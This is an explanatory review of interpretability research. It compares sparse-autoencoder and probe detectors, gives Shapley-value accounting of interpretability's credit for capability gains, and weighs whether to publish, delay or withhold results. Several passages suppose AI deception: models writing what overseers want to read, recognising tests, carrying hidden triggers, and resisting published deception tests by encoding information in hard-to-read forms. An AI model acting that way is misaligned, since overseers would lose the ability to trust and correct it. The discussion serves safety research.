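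A simple probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single sparse-autoencoder feature couldn't fit even its training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the simple probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Simple probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder discards information the task needs.

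The features did help the researchers find flaws in their data. The harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have learned those differences instead of harmfulness. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could uncover such flaws about as well.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a further test on artificial data, for which the researchers knew the correct features because they had chosen them. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The figure may be different for real activations.

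Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after their experiment, but they still expect the method to help in exploring mysterious failures. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports this view. Researchers need examples of a property to train a probe for it, but a sparse autoencoder can show them what has changed inside a model before they know what to look for. Once the auditors suspected that the model was aware of being tested, they could also build directions for that awareness from a few pairs of contrasting prompts.

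### A critic's revised predictions

Around the start of 2025, Charbel-Raphaël revisited his 2023 essay against interpretability and estimated how likely each of its claims was to be correct.

| Claim from 2023 | Chance that it was correct |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering will make little progress on large models | over 90% |
| Interpretability can create a false sense of control | 70% to 90% |
| Other methods usually do the same job better | 30% to 70% |
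| Finding deception with interpretability is out of reach | 30% to 70% |
| Successful interpretability could be harmful because it helps capabilities | 10% to 30% |
| The world is too uncoordinated for public interpretability research | under 10% |

Charbel-Raphaël had become more optimistic about control, partly because simple probes had been surprisingly good at detecting hidden triggers. But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat conventional methods at a practical task on a realistic model. He also weakened his claim about deception, now saying that it was currently much simpler to audit a model without interpretability.

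His review predates the Gemini probes, which match a conventional method's accuracy with far less compute. They are evidence against his claim only if probes count as a mechanistic technique. AuditBench, which came out later, supports his revised claim about auditing. He was less certain about capabilities than the table suggests. He thought interpretability had not boosted them significantly so far, but he would not be very surprised if it led to a new kind of AI that needed much less data.

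### Usefulness and understanding

Neel Nanda, who worked on both the modular addition study and Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders, used to believe interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The reasoning is that a deceptive AI could write whatever its overseers wanted to read, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. In 2025 Nanda argued that people who reason this way hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Superposition and errors in current tools prevent confident conclusions even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything.

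Barring breakthroughs, perhaps by AI systems that do research themselves, he does not expect either approach to provide reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He still wants developers to use interpretability, because it can catch some of what other methods miss and make deception riskier for a model. For the first very powerful systems, he would probably prioritize methods that need fewer resources, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

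This view fits a wider change in the field. Barez and colleagues distinguish ambitious interpretability, which works towards a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from pragmatic interpretability, which develops safety measures and judges them on practical tasks. The Google DeepMind team had already reasoned pragmatically, arguing that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to help with problems as hard as deception, they should make something new possible today.

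Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. Their criteria are how precisely researchers specify an action and how well they have tested it. A paper that suggests its findings "could inform safety research" specifies almost nothing, while a model-editing method with measured results does well on both.

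One critic calls the pragmatic approach a trap because studying internals takes extra work, yet has to compete with prompting and other methods that don't need it. If only the winning methods continue, the critic argues, the field will keep whatever improves a score and drop work that explains how models function. The critic's example is the tool that describes activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which statement, and the describing model might add its own conclusions, so an auditor could read about a plan that the other model never had.

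The critic is right that a better score need not bring better understanding, as the Gemini probes show. But practical tests can reveal when researchers have misunderstood a model. Orgad and colleagues argue that a finding that works in practice is more likely to reflect how the model behaves than to be a quirk of the analysis. They also want exploratory research to continue because it led to applications such as model editing.

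The pragmatic standard does not favour safety over capabilities. Orgad and colleagues count better performance among the improvements that interpretability should deliver, and architecture design is one of the five areas in which they think it has special advantages. They write that interpretability could speed up progress and save labour and computing power if it could help developers identify which changes were worth trying.

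## How much AI progress can be credited to interpretability

Orgad and colleagues describe what interpretability could do for people who design models. It is hard to say how much it has already done, because most advances in AI have several causes and we can't observe what would have happened without one of them. People who agree on every fact about H3 or Mamba can still disagree widely about how much credit interpretability deserves.

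### Dividing the credit for one invention

Counterfactual credit is the part of an advance that would not have happened, or would have come later, without a given piece of research. Suppose a new sequence architecture scores 100 points higher than the previous one, and its designers used both the theory of state space models and an interpretability finding about what such models fail to retain. They would have gained 80 points with the theory alone and 0 with the finding alone, because without the theory they would have had nothing to build.

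Without interpretability the gain would have been 80, so interpretability's counterfactual credit is 20. Without the theory there would have been no gain, so the theory's credit is 100. The two credits add up to 120, more than the whole gain, because both contributions were necessary for the last 20 points and each gets full credit for them.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. It adds the contributions one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average amount by which it changes the total.

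| Order | Theory adds | Interpretability adds |
|---|---|---|
| Theory first | 80 | 20 |
| Interpretability first | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 90 | 10 |

Interpretability's share is therefore 10 points out of 100. This is a reasonable way to divide a prize, but the counterfactual figure of 20 is more useful to someone worried about speeding up AI, because it measures how much worse the architecture would have been without interpretability.

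Both figures shrink if other people would soon have found the same insight. Suppose the architecture stays in use for five years, and engineers would have discovered the missing 20 points by trial and error after one year. Over the five years, the theory without interpretability would have given an average gain of

(1 × 80 + 4 × 100) / 5 = 96

Interpretability's counterfactual credit falls from 20 to 4, and its Shapley value from 10 to 2. If the engineers had needed only three months, the figures would be 1 and 0.5.

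The two measures differ more sharply if a rival team already has the same insight. Removing either interpretability or the rival team then changes nothing, so each has zero counterfactual credit. Interpretability's Shapley value is still 20/6, or about 3.3 points, because it adds 20 points in one of the six possible orders, where it arrives after the theory and before the rival team. Associative recall is close to this case, since researchers were already using it as a test before anyone described induction heads.

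In a real case, nobody observes the 80, so someone has to judge what the designers would have built without the finding. Even the designers may not know.

### The record as each side reads it

In a 2019 forum comment, Chris Olah, who helped found the field, said he thought trial and error, including software that searches automatically for good architectures, was so effective that designing models from an understanding of their internals could not yet compete. He therefore expected interpretability to help with safety well before it sped up capabilities, and wrote that he would be more cautious if it already seemed to be speeding them up.

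Olah's best example of a benefit to capabilities was a study of the checkerboard patterns that often spoiled computer-generated images. Many image networks enlarged a picture by deconvolution, in which each input value contributes to a small patch of output pixels. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, neighbouring patches overlap by one pixel. Pixels along a row then alternate between one contribution and two, which tends to leave a pattern. Engineers can avoid this by resizing the picture and then applying an ordinary convolution. Olah found it striking that the fix did more to make models behave as their designers intended than to raise benchmark scores.

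Someone replied that interpretability might help capabilities indirectly. Theorists would explain today's best models, and experimenters would use the explanations to try fewer bad designs and soon build better models that nobody has explained yet. It is unclear whether this would make anyone safer.

By 2023 the argument had become more heated. A forum post called *Request* asked people to stop deliberately advancing the frontier of AI. One commenter argued that safety and capability research cannot be neatly separated because a good interpretability tool is also a debugging tool, and thought it absurd to build complex networks without the kind of analysis tools that computer-graphics programmers rely on. Another demanded a single example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that interpretability research had decisively influenced, and described its record as "pretty much zero capabilities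 externalities". The example given in reply was Hyena, provided that it lived up to its paper. Hyena's later results make it a weak example.

An older and better example, cited in Potts (2025), *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is 2013 work by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who developed a way to see which parts of an image activate a network's features. They noticed that the first layer of the leading image classifier was poor at picking up patterns of medium fineness. They replaced its 11-pixel-wide filters with 7-pixel-wide ones and got a more accurate classifier. The result was state of the art and came from looking inside a model, though deeper networks overtook it the following year.

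Potts thinks one could make a very long list of such cases. His own includes H3, a set of improvements to vision transformers, and the many fixes that came from studying how attention behaves. He also counts the work on positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's position in the text for a transformer. Researchers studied why the early versions failed on long texts and found replacements that helped make today's long inputs possible. He concedes that much of this analysis was informal and mixed with intuition, but insists that "it is still interpretability work".

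On a definition this broad, almost any engineer who inspects a model before improving it is doing interpretability. Interpretability then deserves a lot of credit, but most of it goes to people who were already trying to build better models. Their successes don't count as capability externalities, which come only from research done for safety. The commenter in 2023 and Potts therefore disagree more about what to count than about what happened. But they do disagree about safety, since the commenter believed that interpretability had advanced it much more than capabilities, while Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to.

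Bereska and Gavves take a middle position in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. They write that interpretability has historically had little impact on capabilities, but list recent exceptions: discoveries about scaling laws, architectures inspired by induction heads, and efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens (the early-exit system CALM).

### Whether scaling laws belong on the list

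Scaling laws are by far the most valuable item on Bereska and Gavves's list. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used. The 2022 study they cite found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its 70-billion-parameter model outperformed one four times as large, trained with about the same computing power, because it was trained on more than four times as much text. As a result, developers changed how they divided computing power between model size and training text.

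But researchers find such laws by training many models and fitting curves to the results, without needing to know what any part of a model computes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., Anthropic, 2022) draws this distinction by comparing scaling laws to thermodynamics and mechanistic interpretability to the physics of individual particles. A physicist can relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature without following a single molecule.

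One-layer transformers do not follow the same scaling laws as larger ones, and the same paper suggests this may be because a single layer cannot form induction heads. If so, interpretability has explained an exception to the scaling laws. However, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported both the laws and the exception in 2020, before anyone had described induction heads, so the explanation can't have contributed to their discovery.

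For these reasons, scaling laws do not belong on a list of mechanistic interpretability's contributions to capabilities. The remaining contributions are architectures that have not displaced the transformer and an early-exit method that saves little computation on most recent models.

### Counting citations and asking researchers

Lists of examples depend on who compiles them. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) takes a more systematic approach to natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. It started with every paper from the field's two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and added the papers that these cited or that cited them, for a total of 185,384. It also surveyed 138 members of the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and sorted 556 influential papers by theme.

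Other researchers do cite interpretability papers. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations came from papers on other subjects, though this finding relies on software to classify papers outside the two conferences. On two sets of papers whose subjects were known, the software correctly distinguished interpretability papers from others 78% and 88% of the time.

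A citation may be only a mention in an introduction, so Mosbach and colleagues used the search engine Semantic Scholar's label for highly influential citations. Among 456 papers on other subjects that were highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed a new method. This is evidence that some researchers build on the findings. But of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability work. They conclude that the most influential papers acknowledge interpretability findings but are probably not driven by them.

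When asked directly, most respondents to the survey thought that progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without interpretability and analysis, but not impossible. The survey had no question about how much slower it would have been. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than the others did. They may know its weaknesses better, or they may be thinking of the average paper while outsiders think of the few famous ones.

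Respondents also rated how important interpretability research is for five areas, and 72% called it very important for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning. The engineering of large language models, which matters most for the pace of AI progress, came last, with 47% calling the research somewhat important and 31% not important. Still, half of all respondents named improving model capabilities as one reason the research matters.

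These results probably overstate the influence of mechanistic interpretability, because Mosbach and colleagues include any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave. Some of the new methods, for example, build on data sets that test models for stereotypes, which involve no study of a model's internals. But the results may also understate that influence, because the starting set leaves out machine-learning conferences, Anthropic's own publications and the forums where much mechanistic work first appears. The survey also provides little evidence about commercial developers, since 41.3% of respondents were PhD students and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research.

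### Why findings are seldom acted on

Two years later, Orgad and colleagues, including Mosbach, define an action as a decision that people make in response to an interpretability finding and "would not have" made otherwise. This is effectively a test of counterfactual credit, and by their account few papers pass it. Conferences accept interpretability papers on the strength of a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough.

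They also find technical obstacles, including small models, weak comparisons and closed weights. Engineers outside the field rarely have the expertise to use the tools, and they have less reason to learn them when something simpler is available.

Their examples of success are hard to score by their own definition. They write that the discovery of induction heads directly influenced Mamba's design, but offer no evidence that its designers would have chosen differently without it. In another example, researchers used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model, to find demonstrations that were making a robot perform worse. The researchers reached state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. That benefit is measurable, but how much of it to credit to influence functions depends on how well a simpler data filter would have worked.

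Researchers at companies that build frontier models don't face several of these obstacles. They have the weights, can work on the newest model, and sit near the engineers who would use a finding. They also have less need to please conference reviewers. The low rate of use in published research is therefore weaker evidence about these companies than about universities.

### The rocket analogy

In *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), the blogger plex argued that the popularity of interpretability is itself suspicious. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget. This surprised plex until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The post suggests that laboratories may fund interpretability for a similar reason. If they can partly see inside a model, they can find where it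 works inefficiently, while the researchers go on believing that their work is purely for safety. The post advises researchers to ask "Who will cite my work?" instead of whether they can imagine a good use for it.

Commenters questioned both halves of the analogy. One pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets instead of developing new ones for the military. Another thought the main aim was to impress neutral countries with the American system. Apollo's technology could have had military uses without those uses being the reason it was funded.

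One sceptic thought that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to AI capabilities. The sceptic believed the field is popular because its projects, unlike most alignment research, are well defined and give quick feedback. Another commenter guessed that direct commercial value explains less than half of the funding for company teams that say they work on preventing an AI takeover, and doubted that interpretability was an exception. Neither had budget figures to settle the question.

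Another suggestion was that interpretability teaches people the skills of an ordinary machine-learning engineer. Young researchers can enter the field knowing that well-paid jobs are open to them if they leave, and companies know how to judge their work. If many of them move to capability teams, interpretability speeds up AI by training engineers for it, even if interpretability's findings are useless. Plex later welcomed this as a separate argument.

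General understanding may also have effects that don't show up in citations. One commenter argued that Olah's work had shaped how a great many people think about neural networks, and so had probably improved many decisions about building them. The commenter compared it to a popular linear algebra textbook, which has surely helped machine learning although nobody can name an advance it caused. The sceptic replied that the intuitions most important for capabilities seem to come from elsewhere, and asked for an example.

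The sceptic also saw a tension between the two arguments. If the benefit of interpretability research is spread thinly across everyone who reads it, a company gains little by paying for it, because its competitors gain as much. The reply was that well-run companies invest in things that pay off only years later. Both arguments could also hold if a company kept its results to itself, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

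### A rough ceiling, and what could replace it

One researcher, known for early work on training models with human feedback, roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety of any kind and ignored side effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The researcher reasoned that even 10% more capability researchers would add only about 3%, because they would partly duplicate each other's work and still be short of computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress, so their effect should be smaller. With a 1% speedup, an advance ten years away would arrive about five weeks sooner.

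Interpretability is only part of safety research, so on this estimate its effect would be even smaller. But the estimate is a guess about averages. Another participant objected that people worried about safety have unusually original ideas, and named H3 as a possible first example. The researcher replied that original ideas contribute little to progress compared with spending more on larger models. In that view, safety-minded people sped up AI mainly when some of them deliberately scaled up models by training GPT-3.

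Statistics on AI progress can't settle how much of it is due to interpretability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index and tracks the best score over time. Suppose such an index rises by 15 points in a year, and interpretability has made progress 1% faster. Without interpretability, the index would have risen by 14.85 points. At that pace, releasing the leading model one week late would make a difference of about 0.3 points, twice the effect of interpretability.

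A larger effect would be visible but still hard to attribute to interpretability, because computing power, training data and training methods all change at the same time. There is no comparison group, since every developer can read the same papers. If the index began to rise faster after an important interpretability result, that result could have caused all, some or none of the acceleration.

Better evidence would have to come from individual design decisions. A developer could keep dated records of where each idea came from and which alternatives its engineers tried. It could also train matched models with and without a component, which would replace the invented 80 and 100 with measurements. Historians of the field could look for components that several teams found independently and compare the dates, to get some idea of how long it usually takes someone to reach a missing insight another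 way.

Experiments could measure how much interpretability tools help. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests explanations of it by editing the prompt. When AI agents had to predict the results of these tests, those with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those that only read the transcript.

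This experiment concerned explanations of behaviour, but a developer could make the same comparison for architecture design. If engineers with interpretability tools needed 10 training runs on average to find the best of 30 designs, and engineers without them needed 15, the tools would have saved a third of the runs.

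## Whether to publish, delay or withhold interpretability results

Researchers usually have to decide what to do with a finding before anyone has measured its effects. They can keep it to themselves, show it to a few colleagues, delay publication for some months, warn the developers it affects, or publish it. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) point out that some forms of publication reach more people than others. A private document reaches a small, trusted circle. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum is public, but an unusually large share of its readers care about alignment. A preprint reaches academics, and a paper at a leading conference reaches the widest audience, most of whom do not work on safety. Authors can't fully control how far their work spreads. For example, the modular addition study spread among academics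 after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

### Who uses a neutral finding first

A commenter on Magdalena Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that a finding that could in principle help safety and capabilities equally would still help capabilities more, because more people work on capabilities and the problems there are easier. Progress on capabilities is also easier to measure. Researchers can compare a new architecture's loss with the old one's, but there is no agreed score for whether a model is secretly deceptive. Incentives favour capabilities as well. According to Hobbhahn and Chan, most people in machine learning either want to make systems more capable or need the publications and jobs that come from doing so.

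Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose 90 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers read a paper. Each capability researcher has a 2% chance of finding a use for it and each safety researcher a 1% chance. The chance that at least one person finds a use is

capabilities: 1 − 0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 84%

safety: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

But counting uses leaves out how much each one helps. One reply to the commenter was that a problem may be easy because there are many ways to solve it, in which case one more way may not help at all. The first workable approach to a problem may help a great deal. Suppose capability researchers already have 20 independent ideas for achieving some gain, each with a 10% chance of success. They have an 88% chance of achieving it, and another such idea would add only about one percentage point. A safety team with no ideas would gain ten points from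 an idea with the same chance of success. The person who replied did not claim that real research looks like this, and allowed that alignment may be so hard that most interpretability does nothing for it.

The small number of safety researchers can even be a reason to publish. If 100 people work on interpretability and 10,000 on capabilities, a paper that saves ten people in each group a year of work saves 10% of the interpretability group's effort that year and 0.1% of the capabilities group's. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post made this argument without the numbers, and concluded that only a finding unusually valuable to capabilities would be worth withholding. The difference in head count is therefore not enough to support the asymmetry argument without evidence that capability researchers turn such findings into gains they would not soon have had anyway.

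As evidence, the commenter on Wache's post said that there were more and better papers using interpretability for capabilities than for alignment. The only new alignment method the commenter could name was activation steering. Others added factual editing and a method similar to steering, inspired by research on a network that plays the board game Othello. These additions make the record less one-sided, although steering and editing are dual-use.

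### The defender's advantage

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), Hobbhahn borrowed an idea from biosecurity, which is to judge research by whether it helps defenders or attackers more. Research on better walls favors defenders, while research on what viruses can do favors attackers. A laboratory that makes a virus deadlier in order to develop a vaccine has certainly created a new threat, but it may never find the vaccine. By contrast, scientists can work on a vaccine against a whole family of viruses without making any of them more dangerous.

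Hobbhahn thinks most interpretability resembles the broad vaccine. If a tool shows that a model is dangerous, the model's operators can act at once, for example by switching it off, whereas an engineer who learns something from the tool still has to invent an improvement. Researchers can develop the tool on existing models and use it on a new model during training, before anyone deploys that model. Capability researchers can also manage without the tool, since they can try a change and see whether the score goes up, but someone who needs to rule out deception will want to check what the model has learned.

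He makes exceptions, since an explanation of one specific phenomenon may give defenders almost no advantage. He worries most about knowledge, such as scaling laws, that lets people improve a system without understanding why the improvement works. He also thought the modular addition study had some chance of helping capabilities in the long run, though he considered it right to publish. Neel Nanda, the study's lead author, replied that any such effect would be indirect and extremely hard to predict.

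The argument applies better to the tools researchers hope to have than to the ones they have now. It depends on tools giving warnings that people can act on, but in AuditBench most tools for reading internals gave the auditing agent little or no help. Some capability uses also need little further work. In a single paper, Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks and released software that exploited them.

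### Closing research near the frontier

In their joint post, written partly in response to worries about H3, Hobbhahn and Chan are less confident that defenders have the advantage. They think a tool's potential to improve capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. Interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far may therefore mean only that it is not yet good enough to matter.

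They recommend publishing widely, except for work that could greatly advance capabilities, which should go first to a few trusted people and organisations. Foundational insights carry the most risk because they can change architectures or training. Detection methods such as probing carry less, and another circuit that confirms an earlier finding carries very little. They advise caution in doubtful cases because nobody can take back a finding once it is online. They also expect a few publications to account for most of the effect, good or bad, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

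Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that interpretability researchers should start working in private before they find serious capability improvements. He expects the field to find these before it makes advanced AI safe, if it succeeds well enough to matter. He still supports interpretability and considers it some of the best safety research that many people can do in small steps. He proposes a network across organisations whose members share findings freely with each other and commit not to use them to advance the frontier.

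Soares guessed in 2023 that the field was not close to insights that could speed up AI capabilities, and he thought secrecy would hinder the field's growth. He therefore does not ask researchers to keep all their work secret now. He also thinks people who favour secrecy should first address the capability research that others publish openly.

His proposal depends on researchers recognising the right moment. One contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, who signed as Lucius, suggested that one sign might be understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training it, that performed about as well as GPT-2. Lucius thought alignment would require about this much understanding, and that it would probably also lead to massive capability gains. But a group that went private just before this point would already have published most of the steps, and someone else could complete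 them. Lucius wanted organisations to start making confidentiality agreements early because they might not have time to build trust later.

A commenter on Soares's post also warned that the researchers most worried about alignment would be the ones to withdraw from open work. That would leave the fastest open development to people who expect alignment to be solved without special effort.

### Values and deception instead of general mechanisms

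Some people would rather change what researchers study than restrict who may read the results. The commenter who made the asymmetry argument wanted researchers to study a model's values, or another subject directly relevant to alignment, instead of transformers in general. Such a project could still be ambitious, provided the researchers reported only findings relevant to the safety problem.

*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), which Elliot Mckernon wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis, makes a similar distinction. Mckernon considers research into an AI's values much safer than research into its plans, because developers could use knowledge of how it plans to improve its planning. Mckernon also considers explanations meant for people safer than those meant for AI systems, which might use them to improve themselves, and thinks work on one narrow mechanism,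 such as the modular addition circuit, is unlikely to have direct uses for capabilities.

Defenders of exploratory research replied that it is unfair to judge the researchers by how many alignment methods they have produced, because their goal is to understand models thoroughly, which may help with unforeseen problems.

Research on safety topics may also be risky to publish. One commenter worried that another developer might use studies of when models show situational awareness to give models more of it. Situational awareness includes a model knowing that it is an AI system and whether someone is testing it. Someone replied that a developer could probably learn as much by testing models' behaviour.

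The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit shows how hard it is to separate targeted research from general research. The auditors asked whether the model recognised tests, but the case for one of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, rests largely on the general theory of superposition. A rule that allowed only research on values and deception might have permitted the audit while blocking the work that suggested how to do it.

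People disagree about whether solving superposition would do more good than harm. The commenter who favoured targeted research expected a solution to bring large safety benefits in the short term, but to do more harm than good if very advanced AI was still far away. Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that understanding superposition better was one of the field's biggest open problems and well worth the externalities.

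### What secrecy costs a young field

Nanda is mainly concerned about how secrecy would affect the field. In a comment on Wache's post, he wrote that interpretability was still reasonably far from being dangerous. He considered it extremely valuable to build a thriving academic field around interpretability, and thought significant barriers to publishing would be toxic to that effort. He also thought safety benefited whenever a capability researcher moved to interpretability.

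Nanda thinks publication can sometimes be harmful. He asks whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. If publishing a result would do more harm than good, he thinks the researcher should probably have chosen another project. Stephen Casper agrees that it is often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish. Both treat the choice of project as the important decision, although Nanda admits that the effects can be hard to predict at that stage. He tells beginners not to worry, since an unsupervised first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental advance in capabilities.

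Secrecy could especially harm the development of tools. A commenter on Soares's post argued that people underestimate this harm because they imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight. In practice it also produces software, which improves as thousands of users complain, fix errors and add options. The commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if, by then, everyone could easily look inside their models and actually did so.

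Errors also last longer when fewer people can check the work. Barez and colleagues defend openness because it allows independent scrutiny and replication, and can expose failures that would otherwise stay hidden. The dispute over group operations supports their argument, since two other teams found what Chughtai and colleagues' published explanation had missed. If that explanation had been shared with only a few researchers, it might still be accepted.

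Secrecy does more harm if, as Amodei argues, interpretability is already behind the rest of AI. If secrecy delayed interpretability by a year and capabilities by a month, interpretability would fall another eleven months behind.

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post doubted that attention from academics is an advantage. The commenter admired Anthropic's research on transformer circuits but expected that publishing it had been quite harmful, because the papers that attract people to safety also inspire architectures such as Hyena. The commenter suggested recruiting through invitation-only workshops. Another commenter, an academic, wrote that his colleagues were going to publish something in any case, so he would rather they published interpretability than ordinary capability research.

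### A rule for deciding

These arguments suggest a simple rule, which is to publish if the expected safety gain exceeds the expected harm from faster AI progress. Each side should count only what publication changes, so it has to leave out whatever others would soon have discovered. For either side, the expected effect is

p × v × m

Here p is the chance that someone uses the result, v is the value or harm of having it one month earlier, and m is the number of months before others would have found it. The table applies the rule to three imaginary results, using invented numbers and measuring value in arbitrary points.

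| Result | Safety gain | Harm from acceleration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory from a toy model | 20% × 10 × 18 = 36 | 5% × 20 × 18 = 18 | +18 |
| Efficiency finding in a large model | 10% × 2 × 6 = 1.2 | 80% × 5 × 3 = 12 | −10.8 |
| Auditing tool for a frontier model | 50% × 10 × 12 = 60 | 10% × 10 × 12 = 12 | +48 |

On these numbers, the researchers should publish the theory and the auditing tool but not the efficiency finding. The two values of m differ for the efficiency finding because developers would discover it themselves in three months, then keep it private for another three.

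The answer for the toy-model theory reverses if the chance that it is used to improve capabilities is above 10% rather than 5%. The history of H3, Hyena and Mamba makes a higher chance plausible, but none of them has replaced the transformer, so the estimate of 20 points of harm a month may be too high. If the theory also had a 1% chance of leading to a breakthrough that did 500 points of harm a month, the expected harm would rise by 90 points and outweigh everything else. An equal chance of an equally large safety breakthrough would cancel this out, but nobody has good data on either chance.

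The crucial assumption for the efficiency finding is how soon others would discover it. If engineers elsewhere were nine days away from the same discovery, the harm would fall to 1.2 points, the same as the safety gain. Engineers found attention sinks while working on memory, which suggests that this can happen. When it does, publication makes little difference to either capabilities or safety.

The auditing tool's value depends on how long it keeps working. If it stopped working after two months, the safety gain would be only 50% × 10 × 2 = 10 points, less than the harm. Developers who can read how a test for deception works may train their models to pass it, so Hobbhahn and Chan advise keeping some tests in reserve. Barez and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable models might also learn to resist a published method by spreading information across their components or encoding it in forms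 that are hard to read.

The rule needs a common unit for both sides, and choosing one is a value judgement. Someone who thinks advanced AI is very likely to end in disaster will count a month of acceleration as a great harm, while someone who expects alignment to be manageable will count it as a small harm or even a benefit. They could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about what to publish.

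### Delay, limited sharing and prior notice

Delay is useful when each month of earlier access does more harm than good. In the example, each month of delaying the toy-model theory loses 2 points of safety and avoids 1 point of harm, so the researchers should publish at once. Each month of delaying the efficiency finding loses only 0.2 points and avoids 4, so they should wait three months, until developers have found it, and then publish. Publishing then does no further harm and still helps safety researchers for three months, a gain of 0.6 points that permanent secrecy would lose.

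However, researchers seldom know when others have made the same discovery, because a company that benefits from a discovery may not announce it. Authors can also lose credit for their work if they delay publication for long. This would most affect students and academics, who need publications for their careers.

Limited sharing keeps more of the benefit than withholding does. Suppose an auditing tool goes only to trusted testers instead of being published. Fewer people can use or improve it, so the chance that it is used for safety falls from 50% to 40%, but the chance that it is used to advance capabilities falls from 10% to 2%.

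| Choice | If the tool lasts 12 months | If publication leads developers to train against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | 60 − 12 = +48 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Share with trusted testers | 48 − 2.4 = +45.6 | +45.6, since developers have not seen it |

In this example, limited sharing does little harm if the fear is unfounded and prevents a large loss if it is justified. Limited sharing works for the tool because a few testers can provide most of the benefit. It would work less well for a general theory, because nobody knows in advance who will find a use for the theory.

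A trusted circle is also hard to maintain. If each of 50 members had a 1% chance of leaking a finding each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40%. A smaller circle is safer but has fewer critics, and it tends to exclude newcomers and people without connections. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post proposed a website where authors choose their readers, with legal agreements against using the work for capabilities, but admitted having no good answer for independent researchers and small organisations. Wache suggested learning from military research, but thought the precautions could be less strict because no adversary was trying very hard to gain access.

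Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who find a weakness in a particular model tell its developer before they publish. This gives the developer time to fix the weakness, but the fix doesn't reach copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and a slow developer could delay a paper that its customers ought to see. Barez and colleagues also advise against ever publishing some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour.

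Warning a developer before publication makes much less sense for a general insight into training or architecture. The developer has no flaw to fix and is the one best placed to use the insight to build a stronger model.

### What organisations do

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its internal policy on hazardous information in July 2022. The policy was meant to prevent the spread of findings that could speed up the development of advanced AI. Staff had to mark every project as secret, private or public. They could share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups, and had to consult the project's leader or a coordinator if in doubt. The policy was close to what Hobbhahn and Chan recommended the following year, but it covered a single company, whose managers could enforce it.

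The largest developers publish a good deal of interpretability research. Examples from 2026 include Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Google's work on Gemini probes and Alibaba's sparse autoencoders. These developers disclose much less about how they design and train their strongest models. OpenAI, for instance, has described the architecture of gpt-oss but not that of its best models. Outsiders would need such details to tell whether an interpretability finding had improved a frontier model.

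A commercial developer may also withhold a finding for reasons unrelated to safety. A method that makes training cheaper is worth more to a company if competitors don't have it. Keeping the method secret slows its spread, but the company can still use it to build a stronger model. Soares's network would require its members to give up that use as well. Casper goes further and argues that people who do risky research should have no stake in the profits. Employees of frontier companies often have such a stake, and they also have the best access to the models' internals.
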